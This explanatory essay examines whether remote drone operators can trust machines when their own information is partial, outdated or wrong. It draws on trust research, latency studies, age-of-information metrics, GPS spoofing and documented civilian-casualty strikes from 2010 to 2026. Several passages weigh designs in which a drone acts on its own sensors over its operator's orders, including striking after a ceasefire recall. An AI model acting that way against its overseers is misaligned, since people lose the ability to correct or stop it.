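# Trusting a military machine whose remote human operator has partial, outdated or incorrect information

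## What does it mean to trust a machine whose operator is far away?

Armed forces direct many of their weapons from a distance. The person who flies or supervises an armed drone may sit in another country and follow events through a video feed, a map and other people's reports. Software on the aircraft does some of the flying, tracks vehicles and, in some designs, selects targets. Problems arise when the operator's information conflicts with the aircraft's sensor data. Engineers, psychologists and philosophers have written about whether people can trust a machine in that position, but they do not all mean the same thing by trust.

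In an invented example, a reconnaissance aircraft photographs a long vehicle under trees beside a farm track at 14:00, and an analyst marks it as a mobile missile launcher. At 14:30 an operator 3,000 kilometres away orders a drone to strike it. When the drone arrives, its camera shows a long vehicle with a tarpaulin over the back and about a dozen people around it, several of them carrying boxes. The operator did not mention people in the order, and has not yet seen this image because the link is slow.

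What happens next depends on the designer, the commander, the remote operator, the machine and the adversary. The designer decided, perhaps years earlier, what the drone's software does when its view does not match its order. The commander set the mission and its limits and answers for them. The remote operator, who in a small unit may be the same person as the commander, directs the drone and sees the scene only through links and reports. The adversary has good reason to move the launcher, cover it with a tarpaulin, jam the link or leave a dummy under the trees.

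What the operator believes about the scene at a given moment, true or not, is the operator's picture. The awkward thing about the camera image is that it fits three different faults in that picture:

- **Outdated.** The launcher stood there at 14:00, drove off at 14:10, and a lorry has since pulled into the shade.
- **Partial.** The vehicle is the launcher, but the photograph did not show the villagers who live behind the trees.
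- **Incorrect.** The analyst misread a drilling rig, and there never was a launcher.

Each fault calls for a different response. If the launcher has left, somebody should look for it elsewhere. If it is still there with villagers around it, somebody has to judge whether destroying it could justify the harm to them. If the analyst misread the photograph, somebody has to cancel the strike and recheck everything else that analyst marked today. It may also be that the operator's information is correct and the people with boxes are the launcher's crew.

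The word "trust" here covers both whether the operator may rely on the drone while unable to check it and whether the drone should carry out an order based on faulty information. Only the human trusts in the ordinary sense. The drone relies on an order only in the sense that its designer made the software follow the order whatever the camera shows. The two questions are connected because an operator who sends out a drone is relying partly on how its designer chose to handle mistaken orders. A drone that always obeys is easy to rely on until an order is wrong. Letting the drone withhold fire protects operators from some of their own errors, but they then have to worry that it will withhold fire when the order is right.

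### Trust and calibration

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on the machine, and trustworthiness is whether the machine merits it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of the psychological research, defines trust more precisely as the attitude that an agent (a person or a piece of automation) will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Beliefs about the machine shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Reliance is that behaviour, and it does not always match trust. An operator may trust the drone's automatic mode but have no time to switch it on, or distrust it but use it anyway because no other aircraft is near the farm track.

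Lee and See also quote the definition of trust most widely used when they wrote, from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in which the trusting party accepts being vulnerable to another "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control" them. This definition fits a remote operator well. According to Lee and See, trust replaces supervision when direct observation becomes impractical. For an operator 3,000 kilometres away on a slow link, direct observation is impractical much of the time.

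People can trust a machine too much or too little. Breaking Defense (2017) cited Patriot air-defence missiles shooting down friendly aircraft as an example of too much trust, and also warned of the opposite danger. Lee and See give civilian examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See recommend calibration, which means matching a person's trust to what the automation can do. Overtrust, which exceeds the machine's capabilities, leads to misuse, while distrust, which falls short of them, leads to disuse.

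An operator's trust can match a machine's average reliability and still be wrong on every flight. Suppose the drone's software tells launchers from lorries correctly 96 times in 100 in clear air and 64 times in 100 through smoke, and smoke covers half its flights (again, illustrative numbers). Overall it is right 80 times in 100, but an operator who treats every identification as 80 per cent reliable trusts it too little in clear air and too much in smoke. Lee and See call the missing quality temporal specificity, meaning that trust follows the machine's capability from moment to moment. They add functional specificity, for trust that differs between functions, since the same software might recognise vehicles well and count people badly. They also ask for resolution, which is too low if the operator's confidence moves only between 78 and 82 per cent as the software's accuracy moves between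 64 and 96 per cent.

Calibrated trust matches how well the machine performs in the current conditions. Distance makes trust hard to calibrate because the operator learns about the smoke over the same link as everything else. An operator with an outdated picture of the farm track will therefore often have an outdated picture of how well the drone is working. Experiments are needed to show how well real operators calibrate their trust despite this.

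### Knowing what it will do, and knowing why

Lee and See name three bases for trust in automation: performance (what the automation does and has done), process (how its algorithms work and whether they suit the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it and whether the present use is one they intended). They cite research on human relationships that found trust based on understanding someone's motives to be less fragile than trust based only on reliable performance.

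*Trust but Verify* (Roff and Danks, 2018) draws a similar contrast for weapons, between trust as predictability and a deeper, interpersonal trust that comes from understanding the values, beliefs and dispositions of whoever one is trusting. Predictability is enough for ordinary artefacts such as a rifle, which a soldier needs to fire when the trigger moves. It is not enough between soldiers, because battle creates situations that no training covered, and each soldier has to rely on the others' reasons for acting without knowing in advance what they will do. In the slides of a talk, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, Roff and Danks call these "thin" and "thick" trust, and say that autonomous weapons fit neither. Such a weapon can behave in new ways even in familiar surroundings, which undermines thin trust, and it has no human beliefs or desires for a soldier to understand,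 which removes the usual basis for thick trust. They conclude, as a paradox, that more autonomy leads to less trust.

Their argument is based on changing contexts. Distance supplies another reason, which would hold even for a drone that never did anything surprising. To predict a machine's action, a person must know both how it responds to situations and which situation it is in. Suppose a drone's rule is to strike if the camera confirms a launcher with nobody within 100 metres, and otherwise to circle. The operator can know this rule by heart and still not know whether the drone will fire, because the operator does not know who is standing under the trees. Danks comes close to this point in Increment's interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, where he describes these weapons as systems whose functioning is not entirely predictable given the knowledge of the person deploying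 them. The operator can still be confident that, whatever the camera shows, the drone will respond in a way the operator would have endorsed on seeing the same thing. That is confidence in the machine's priorities, which is much closer to thick trust than to thin trust.

Does it make sense to speak of a drone's values? Danks is wary of attributing human motives to machines. In *Finding trust and understanding in autonomous technologies* (2017), he gives the example of a ball rolling into the road. A human driver slows down because a child may be running after it. A self-driving car may register only an obstacle and swerve around it at full speed. Passengers who assumed that the car shared their reasons would discover their mistake when a child might be in its path. *Trust in AI*, from the London defence institute RUSI, defines trust more narrowly, as holding certain expectations of an AI's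 behaviour, without reference to its intentions or morality.

The two positions are perhaps closer than they look. "Values" can mean the priorities that designers built in, such as whether the people or the launcher should come first, and an operator can learn those without imagining a mind behind them. But the priorities only help if the software recognises the situation they are meant for. A drone designed to protect villagers may still fire if its software does not detect them. Danks tells Increment that this is the weak spot, because engineers are good at building systems that are reliable in particular contexts, but those systems are not necessarily good at telling which context they are in or noticing that it has changed.

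Roff and Danks concluded in 2018 that existing practice in procurement, training and deployment gave soldiers no way to develop the deeper trust. In their slides, they suggest three remedies, all of which may be needed together: a specialist handler for each machine, as with military animals; training the machine with its whole unit, in boot camp or on low-stakes missions; and a development process that leaves everyone understanding what the weapon is for. These remedies do little for a remote operator who works with a different drone on every shift.

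### In, on and out of the loop

How much an operator has to take on trust also depends on how much the operator has delegated to the machine. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which supplies the usual terms, distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapon systems by who selects the targets. A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Some autonomous systems are operator-supervised, which means that a human can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

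Academics more often describe the human as in, on or out of the decision loop. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) roughly matches the two sets of terms and describes real systems.

A weapon with a human *in* the loop attacks only targets that a person has chosen. Operators largely piloted earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition (a drone that can circle before diving into its target), and gave up control only at the final dive. Its guidance could keep pursuing the selected target even if the data link failed.

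With a human *on* the loop, the machine can run the whole sequence while a person watches and may interrupt. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones this way. Yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision to engage or abort, which would put the human *in* the loop. So whether a human is in or on the loop can depend as much on how an army uses a weapon as on what the weapon can do.

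When a human is *out* of the loop, their role ends at launch. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, finds and destroys radar emitters by itself and arguably meets the American definition of an autonomous weapon. Russia's much newer V2U can reportedly use AI to select and attack targets without operator control.

None of these labels records how old the human's information was. In the invented case, the drone is semi-autonomous and the human is in the loop because the operator selected the launcher, but the operator did so from a photograph taken half an hour before the order. Just Security gives a similar example. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks spotted by aerial reconnaissance 20 minutes earlier, and by the time the swarm arrives the tanks have scattered to find cover. Just Security calls the American definition unclear on whether the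 swarm may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, and says that such a hunt would arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the original choice of target. The same thing could happen at the farm track. If the launcher has gone and the software starts searching the neighbouring fields for it, the semi-autonomous drone begins to look like an autonomous weapon, even though its code hasn't changed.

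The human's role may be changing. According to a June 2026 Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, revised American targeting doctrine describes a future shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, and that it lets commanders act on the "most current and accurate operational picture possible". For a remote operator, even the best possible picture may be incomplete, outdated or wrong.

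### What the camera cannot show

So far the drone has had better information than its operator, because its camera is close to the scene and its image is fresh. But the newest view does not always settle whether the drone or the operator should prevail. Suppose the launcher is exactly where the order placed it, nobody is near it, and every check the drone's software can run supports the strike. At 14:35 the two governments announce a ceasefire. The operator hears of it and calls the drone back.

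A drone's cameras can't show that a ceasefire has been agreed, so a drone designed to rely on its own sensors over what a human tells it would violate the ceasefire even after being told about it.

A remote human who knows less than the machine about the scene may still know more about the wider war. The commander may know, for example, that friendly troops captured the launcher at 14:15, or that its crew has offered to surrender. Such knowledge can also be a reason to attack. An intercepted call might establish that the people with boxes are soldiers in civilian clothes, loading the launcher for another salvo. The Future of Life Institute's *Who's to Blame (Part 5)* describes an invented case in which an autonomous weapon wrongly classes a house as a sniper's nest, fires a rocket-propelled grenade at it and kills ten civilians. Soldiers who had fought in the area would have known that a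 sniper was unlikely to choose the house, because glare from a nearby glass building spoiled the view from that side of the street at the hours when patrols came past. An operator 3,000 kilometres away might well lack that local experience too, but the case shows that a machine at the scene, with working sensors, can still miss a crucial fact.

Whether the human knows less than the machine depends on the subject. The drone's camera shows the people under the trees, while the operator knows about the ceasefire. A drone that always follows the order will sometimes fire on villagers around a lorry, and one that always acts on its camera footage will sometimes attack after the war has stopped. The designer cannot solve this just by having the drone and operator share all their information, because news of the ceasefire has to travel over the same link as the video. If that link fails at 14:34,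 the drone has a clear view and an order that was valid when the operator gave it, but it cannot find out that the order is no longer valid.

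## How does an operator's picture become partial, outdated or wrong?

Information about the farm track reaches the operator through a camera, a radio link, usually a satellite, and at least one other person. Some of it can go missing, arrive late or change at each step, and the operator sees only the end result.

### From the farm track to the screen

A camera zoomed in far enough to identify a vehicle covers very little ground. With a two-degree field of view, a camera centred on the vehicle from five kilometres away covers a strip about 175 metres wide, so a house 150 metres to the side is out of frame. Zooming out would show the house but make the vehicle harder to identify. *Augmenting camera images for operators of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, a conference paper from the Dutch research institute TNO, attributes poor awareness of the scene to the small field of view and the operator's remote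 position.

More detail is lost before the image leaves the aircraft, because raw video is too large for most radio links. Software compresses it by sending fewer frames, fewer pixels or coarser detail. If the image of that strip is 1,920 pixels wide, each pixel covers about 9 centimetres of ground. At 480 pixels, each covers 36 centimetres, and a person seen from above is only one or two pixels wide. An operator who sees nobody in the second image has learned little about whether anybody is there. Another TNO report, *Visual support in camera control from a moving unmanned aerial vehicle*, adds that limited bandwidth lowers the update rate, which makes operators lose awareness of the scene and have trouble tracking targets.

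Better cameras put more load on the link between a drone and its operator. Baghal, writing at the US Air Command and Staff College in 2016, warned that satellite links had not kept pace with the data that drone sensors produce. Newer satellites have improved the link to the drone more than the link back. *A Vertical Look at UAV Connectivity in the Wild* (2026) reports test flights of a drone with both a mobile-phone connection and a terminal for Starlink, a network of low-orbit satellites. Starlink delivered more than 25 megabits per second to the drone, ample for carrying orders, in 95 per cent of readings. Speeds from the drone, which limit the video its operator can receive, were below 5 megabits per second in about 65 per cent of readings on both networks. One stream of high-definition video needs roughly 5 megabits per second.

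People also lose information as they pass it on. Suppose the analyst who studies the 14:00 photograph writes "long vehicle, probable launcher, view partly blocked by trees". A duty officer shortens this to "probable launcher", and whoever updates the map places a launcher symbol, because the map has no symbol for "probable". The operator now sees a definite launcher, though the analyst called it only probable. The map under the symbol may be much older than the photograph. If a survey three years ago recorded the farm as abandoned and a family has since moved in, the screen still shows an abandoned farm, and it looks just as current as the symbol added this afternoon.

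### How long the signal takes

Most of the older figures for armed drones assume satellites in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator. A radio signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel up to one and back down, and processing adds to that. Thirtyacre, in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat* (2022), puts the one-way delay between 0.25 and 1 second, citing a Dutch defence report from 2005. CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc* gives about a second from the United States to a drone over Yemen. The delay occurs twice, once when the image travels to the operator and once when the command travels to the drone. At a second each way, a lorry doing 60 kilometres an hour moves 33 metres between the camera capturing it and the drone receiving a command, even if the operator responds instantly.

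Commands to a remote machine and the signals it sends back can take different amounts of time to arrive. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) tested a one-tenth-scale car over a wireless network where commands took about 100 milliseconds to reach the car and signals took about 300 milliseconds to return.

Communication delays are falling. The National Guard reports that a satellite upgrade for the MQ-9 Reaper, a large American armed drone, cut latency by a factor of ten and more than doubled bandwidth, according to the upgrade's test manager. In *A Vertical Look at UAV Connectivity in the Wild*, 95 per cent of Starlink round trips took less than 50 milliseconds. *Multi-Connectivity for UAVs* (2026) reports slower satellite round trips of 150 to 200 milliseconds, compared with about 30 on a private 5G network and about 5 on a mesh network, in which aircraft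 pass data to one another. In the same tests, the links differed more in how long they took to recover after a break. The mesh and 5G links needed a few seconds, but the satellite link needed a few minutes. In three minutes, a launcher can leave the farm track where the operator last saw it.

### What delay does to the person steering

Delays too short to make a report outdated can still make an aircraft very hard to fly. In *UAVs test crash in simulator during latency testing in latency testing*, Milliman describes US Navy engineers adding delay to simulated landings of two drones, the Predator and the Pioneer, to find how much made operators lose control. In a crewed F/A-18 fighter, less than a tenth of a second passes between moving the controls and perceiving the result. One Pioneer operator said that when the simulated drone did not respond, he would add more input, and "then it all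 catches up and I overcorrect the other way." He and his colleagues crashed it hundreds of times.

Control can break down quite suddenly as delay grows. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) reports 180 simulated drives in which a lane-keeping program took the place of a human driver. The program stayed in its lane reliably when the video was less than 150 milliseconds old, but completed far fewer drives when the delay exceeded about 225 milliseconds.

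People can adapt to delay in ways that a fixed program can't, but they may have to slow down and work harder. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), ten volunteers steered a simulated robot along a set route under six delays, from zero to 500 milliseconds. As the delay grew, they drove more slowly, apparently to keep control, but still strayed further from the route. Speed and accuracy both first fell significantly between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Electrical recordings from the scalp changed earlier, between 100 and 200 milliseconds, in a pattern that the researchers link to heavier mental workload, so an operator may be working harder before their driving visibly worsens. The researchers also propose that mental effort reaches a ceiling at 400 milliseconds, because the recordings did not differ significantly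 between 400 and 500. With only ten participants, however, the study may have been too small to detect a difference.

Thirtyacre tested far more skilled people, 29 fighter pilots, who each flew 12 simulated dogfights against a computer-controlled opponent with round-trip delays from zero to 1.25 seconds. Scores for position ran from 1 (directly behind the opponent and pointing at it) to −1 (directly in front of it). A delay of 0.25 seconds made no significant difference, and many pilots did not notice it. At 1.25 seconds, the average score dropped by 0.41 in fights that began at high speed and 0.47 in those that began at low speed. In preliminary trials at 1.5 seconds or more, pilots often flew into the ground. The pilots' better aircraft let them stay on the offensive even at 1.25 seconds, so the drop is more informative than the final score.

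A dogfight is much harder than circling over a parked vehicle, and none of these numbers is a safe limit for strikes. But one of Thirtyacre's observations about the pilots probably carries over to strikes. As the delay grew, they spent most of their time orienting themselves, deciding and correcting the aircraft, and only occasionally went back to observing. The delay made their picture of the opponent older and also left them less time to update it.

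### Perceiving, understanding, projecting

Letting an autopilot steer removes the overcorrection and turns the operator into a supervisor. Whether a supervisor has a better picture depends on more than what the screen shows. *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, an influential 1995 paper by Endsley, divides awareness of a changing situation into three levels. At the farm track, the operator would first perceive a long vehicle and a dozen people, then understand that they are unloading a lorry, and then project that they will still be there in ten minutes. Each level depends on the one before, so an operator who misses the people cannot predict where they will go.

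*Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care*, a study of 200 reported hospital incidents, reproduces Endsley's list of what can go wrong at each level. It fits drone operators well:

- **Perceiving.** The data never arrived or was hard to make out, or the person failed to look, misread it or forgot it. An operator whose link drops has no data, while one who is busy with another drone may have the data and not look.
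- **Understanding.** The person has an incomplete or wrong mental model, or leans too heavily on default assumptions. An operator who has been told to expect a launcher may take boxes of vegetables for missile parts.
- **Projecting.** The person extends a current trend too far. The launcher has not moved for an hour, so the operator assumes that it will still be there when the drone arrives.

Endsley treats attention and working memory as critical limits on situation awareness, and these limits help explain why supervising can erode it. People who steer a vehicle themselves have to watch what each input does and predict what the next one will do to avoid crashing, so they perceive, understand and project as part of the task. Supervisors have to do all three deliberately while watching a screen on which nothing happens most of the time, and often other screens as well. The software may also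 show them a conclusion ("launcher, 94 per cent") without the evidence for it, so they never form a view of their own. If the automation then fails or requires a decision, they have to rebuild all three levels of awareness in seconds. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* failed to notice that their ship was off course even over a whole day.

Manual control over a delayed link used up attention that Thirtyacre's pilots needed for observing, which is a reason to doubt that operators should do all the flying themselves. Automation can free that attention, but the operator's picture improves only if the attention goes to the scene rather than to a second or third drone.

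### How old is the picture, and is it still true?

Engineers who design monitoring networks have a standard measure of how stale a picture is. Kaul, Yates and Gruteser introduced this "age of information" in *Real-time status: How often should one update?*, and later work, such as *The Age of Information* (2016), extended it to several sources at once. The age at time *t* is

age = *t* − *U*(*t*),

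where *U*(*t*) is the time stamp of the latest update received. At 14:30 the photograph taken at 14:00 has an age of 30 minutes.

This number rises by a minute every minute, whatever happens at the farm track. Maatouk, Kriouile and colleagues (2019), in *The Age of Incorrect Information*, object that it penalises a monitor whose knowledge is still perfectly correct. Simply counting errors has the opposite weakness, because a monitor that wrongly believes a machine to be at normal temperature gets the same penalty whether the machine has been overheating for a minute or for an hour. Their alternative combines the two. Let *X*(*t*) be the true state of the scene, let *X̂*(*t*) be the operator's belief about it, and let *V*(*t*) be the last time at which the belief was correct. In its simplest form,

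age of incorrect information = *t* − *V*(*t*) if *X̂*(*t*) ≠ *X*(*t*), and 0 otherwise.

If the analyst misread a drilling rig, the belief was never correct and *V*(*t*) has no value. *Age of Incorrect Information in Random Access Channels without Feedback* (2023) avoids this difficulty by counting from the moment the receiver's estimate became wrong, which here is 14:00. The three versions of the farm track then look like this, in minutes:

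| Time | Age of information | Incorrect age: launcher still there | Incorrect age: launcher left at 14:10 | Incorrect age: never a launcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:05 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 14:15 | 15 | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| 14:30 | 30 | 0 | 20 | 30 |

The ordinary age is the same in all three versions. Only the age of incorrect information separates an old picture that is safe to act on from one that isn't, so it suits remote strikes better. It also grows the longer the picture stays wrong, which makes sense here up to a point. A launcher that left 20 minutes ago at 40 kilometres an hour may be 13 kilometres away, which leaves a much larger area to search. But a missile that hits the wrong lorry does the same harm whether the picture went wrong one minute ago or 20. Maatouk and colleagues allow for this by letting designers choose other penalties, including one that ignores small errors and one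 that starts only after a set time.

The measure covers only what the designer included in *X*. If *X* records whether a launcher is present but not whether people are, a picture that omits a dozen villagers can still score zero, the best possible value. The operator also cannot calculate the measure, because that would require knowing the truth. The drone is better placed to calculate it. In the model that Maatouk and colleagues use, the transmitter observes the true state and learns from acknowledgements what the monitor believes. They show that when power does not limit transmission, sending an update every time minimises both kinds of age. When power is scarce, the transmitter has to choose when to send. By the same reasoning, a drone on a low-bandwidth link could first send whichever image contradicts its order, provided its software has interpreted the image correctly.

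### Working out the odds

What an operator can estimate is the probability that a belief still holds. *Minimizing the Age of Incorrect Information for Real-time Tracking* (2021) gives each monitor such a probability and updates it as time passes. For the farm track, suppose that the launcher has a 10 per cent chance of leaving in each five minutes, whatever happened in the five minutes before (all the probabilities here are illustrative). The chance that it stays through one interval is 0.9. Half an hour contains six intervals, so the chance that it stays through all of them is

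0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53.

The operator who orders the strike at 14:30 using the 14:00 photograph therefore has a roughly even chance of hitting a launcher that is still there. After an hour the chance is 28 per cent. This assumes that a launcher never returns once it has left. If an absent launcher had the same 10 per cent chance of driving back in each interval, the chance of finding it there after 30 minutes would be about 63 per cent.

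Facts in the same photograph go out of date at different rates. If a barn has a 1 per cent chance of changing in each five minutes, there is a 94 per cent chance that the picture of it is still right after half an hour. If "nobody within 100 metres" has a 40 per cent chance of ceasing to hold in each five minutes, the chance that it has held throughout is about 5 per cent. A commander therefore can't judge from the photograph's age alone how far to trust each fact in it, because after half an hour it is good evidence about the barn and almost none about bystanders. A satellite delay matters little for a fact like a launcher's presence. If the launcher has a 10 per cent chance of leaving in each five minutes, the chance that it leaves during a one-second delay is about 0.04 per cent.

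If the drone's camera clearly shows the launcher at 14:30, the probability that it is there returns to nearly 100 per cent, then falls to 90 by 14:35. Without that new sighting, the probability also depends on how reliable the original photograph was. Suppose the analyst had only an 80 per cent chance of reading it correctly. The chance that there was a launcher and that it is still there half an hour later, at 14:30, is then 0.8 × 0.53, or about 42 per cent, so the order is more likely to be wrong than right.

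Forwarding a report does not make the observation in it any more recent. If headquarters forwards the analyst's message at 14:25, the message is five minutes old at 14:30 but the observation is still 30 minutes old. A system that stamps each message with the time it was sent will make the observation look newer to the operator than it is.

Copies of a report can also create false confidence. Suppose a launcher and a lorry were equally likely beforehand, and an analyst identifies either one correctly 80 per cent of the time. One report of a launcher makes the odds 4 to 1 that it is one. Three such reports, made independently by different analysts from separate images, would raise the odds to 64 to 1, or about 98 per cent. If all three reports trace back to one analyst and one photograph, the odds are still 4 to 1. The operator needs to know where each report came from, but a summary is likely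 to leave that out.

### When someone is choosing what the operator sees

So far, the losses of signal have had nothing to do with events on the battlefield. In one case, described in a U.S. Department of Defense accident report, a Reaper was on final approach to an airfield when the ground station lost the aircraft's signal because another Reaper on the ground was transmitting at high power. The aircraft crashed, at a cost of about $10.3 million. The interference was accidental, so the crew could infer nothing about an enemy's plans from the lost signal.

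An adversary who jams the link can time the outage to hide a movement. Suppose that a launcher drives off in 10 of every 100 intervals and its crew jams the link in 8 of those 10. In the 90 intervals when the launcher stays, the link fails for other reasons 5 per cent of the time, which adds 4.5 outages. The launcher has left in 8 of the 12.5 outages, so an operator who loses the picture should raise the estimated chance that it has just left from 10 per cent to 64 per cent. If outages were equally common in both cases, the estimate would stay at 10 per cent. The staleness formula does not count an outage as evidence of movement, which is right for random loss. When the enemy controls the jammer, the formula greatly overstates the chance that the old picture is still correct.

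Spoofing replaces real information with false information. Signals from navigation satellites travel more than 20,000 kilometres and arrive very weak, so a transmitter on the ground can easily overpower them. In 2012 a University of Texas team spoofed a drone that used civilian GPS, which is not encrypted. *Drone Hack*, by Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, describes how the false signals made the drone's receiver register a climb, so the drone flew itself downwards. It says the transmitter was half a mile away, while the team's Scientific American article, *Better Security Measures Are Needed Before Drones Roam the U.S. Airspace*, gives the distance as about half a kilometre. Military GPS signals are encrypted and much harder to forge, but an adversary can still jam them.

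Interference has since become routine near several wars. bb.lv's *В Латвии сообщили о сотнях GPS-помех в небе* (2026) reports 26 cases in Latvian airspace in 2022 and 1,276 in 2025, with a slight fall in early 2026. Hunt's *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (2026) cites an estimate of about 900 affected flights a day. Some airline pilots have seen their position on the cockpit map jump miles from their real route, or heard a warning to pull up while flying at a safe altitude. For a remote operator, a shifted position can make even a sharp image misleading. The camera shows a real lorry, but the software places it at the wrong point on the map, perhaps where the launcher should be.

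Hunt also describes false signals spreading from an aircraft's GPS receiver to its clocks and weather radar, which depend on GPS too. Several instruments can then agree and all be wrong. Pilots can check them against inertial sensors, which measure the aircraft's own motion, or against transmitters on the ground, because the spoofer has not affected either.

Deception can also keep an operator's information wrong after a fresh look. Suppose the launcher leaves at 14:10 and the crew puts a wooden dummy in its place. At 14:30 the drone sends a clear new image of the dummy, and the age of the operator's information drops to almost zero. The age of incorrect information is 20 minutes and still rising, because the operator still believes the launcher is there, and is now more confident of it. A second drone with the same kind of camera would photograph the same dummy. A heat sensor might show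 that the dummy has no warm engine, unless the crew has used a stove to imitate the heat.

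## What has gone wrong when remote operators acted on a bad picture?

Four American strikes are documented well enough to show how the military's picture of a target can be wrong. They hit a convoy in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, in 2010, a hospital in Kunduz in 2015, a family's car in Kabul in 2021 and a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026. Only Uruzgan and Kabul involved drones. A crewed gunship attacked the hospital and cruise missiles hit the school, but in all four cases the people who approved the strike could not see the target for themselves.

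People made every one of these decisions, so none of the cases is direct evidence of how an autonomous machine would have behaved. Investigators examined these cases because they went wrong, and a strike based on a doubtful picture that turns out to be right seldom leads to a public report. The four cases can therefore show how errors arise but not how common they are.

### Uruzgan, February 2010

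Before dawn on 21 February 2010, American special forces and Afghan troops were operating near the village of Khod when an aircraft crew noticed three vehicles moving. Intercepted radio calls suggested that insurgents were gathering to attack. A Predator drone followed the vehicles for more than three hours. Its crew watched from Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, while video analysts known as screeners watched from Florida. The drone crew came to believe that the passengers were fighters heading for the troops. The troops' commander relied on the crew's reports and approved a strike, and American helicopters fired on the convoy.

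The passengers were civilians, including women and children. Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated for the US military, estimated that up to 23 people were killed. The Los Angeles Times later reported an American count of 15 or 16, while elders in the victims' home villages counted 23.

The video was only seconds old throughout, so the errors came from how people interpreted it and what they passed on. The screeners, in Florida, typed messages reporting possible children. Members of the drone crew doubted this, and in radio exchanges with the troops the children were described as adolescents, who could also be fighters. The warning weakened at each step, much as the word "probable" was dropped from "probable launcher" before it reached the map. When the vehicles turned away from the troops, the crew thought the convoy was trying to outflank the troops. McHale blamed the crew's "inaccurate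 and unprofessional reporting". He also faulted command posts in Afghanistan for not giving the officer the evidence that the convoy was no threat.

### Kunduz, October 2015

In the early hours of 3 October 2015, an AC-130 gunship, a large aircraft with guns along one side, fired 211 shells at a trauma hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). MSF counted 42 dead. The crew thought they were attacking an Afghan intelligence service building a few hundred metres away, which Taliban fighters had reportedly occupied. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the region, published its investigation in April 2016.

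It describes a series of failed checks. The gunship took off early in response to an urgent call, without the usual briefing or the list of sites that crews must not strike. The hospital was on that list, and MSF had sent its coordinates to the American military again a few days earlier. During the flight, a fault cut off the aircraft's video and electronic messages, leaving only voice radio. The crew then moved further out after what they took for a missile launch. At that distance, the targeting system matched the intended target's correct coordinates to an open field. The crew looked for a large building nearby that fitted the description they had received, and settled on the hospital.

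There were two more chances to catch the mistake. When the gunship returned to its original orbit, the same coordinates pointed at the right building, but the crew kept relying on the description of the target. A minute before firing, they gave headquarters at Bagram the position of the building they were about to attack. Staff there had access to the list of protected sites but did not notice that the position matched the hospital's. The American commander on the ground could see neither building.

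### Kabul, August 2021

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport, American drones followed a white Toyota Corolla for about eight hours. The US military had intelligence that the bomber's group would use such a car in another attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, stopped at a building that analysts linked to the plot, and he and others loaded containers that the analysts took for explosives. When he reached home, a drone fired a missile at the car, killing ten civilians, seven of them children.

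Ahmadi worked for an American aid organisation. The New York Times reported two weeks later that the containers had probably held water, and the Pentagon admitted its mistake the following week. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, attributed the strike to execution errors combined with confirmation bias (reading new evidence as support for what one already believes) and communication breakdowns. He found that the recording showed a child in the area about two minutes before the launch, though this was easy to miss in real time. CNN reported that the CIA had also warned of civilians at the site, possibly children, but only seconds before the missile hit.

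Eight hours of watching didn't correct the picture, perhaps because a man loading water looks, from above, like a man loading explosives. More hours of the same video could make the analysts more confident without giving them any better reason to be. To illustrate, suppose they began with a 10 per cent chance that the driver was the bomber, or odds of 1 to 9, and then saw him do three suspicious things. If an aid worker is just as likely to do those things as a bomber, the odds should stay at 1 to 9. If the analysts treat each one as four times as likely if he is a bomber, they multiply the odds by 4 three times and get 64 to 9, or 88 per cent.

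### Minab, February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school and its grounds in the southern city of Minab. Counts of the dead differ. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) lists 120 pupils, 26 staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic, 156 in total. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported at least 168 children and 14 teachers killed, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

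The building had once been part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, one of Iran's armed forces. According to Just Security, it was separated from the base between 2013 and 2016, when a fence went up, the watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. The school had blue and pink walls and a sports field painted on the asphalt, and it had been online for years. The Pentagon declined to comment on the school's online presence, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

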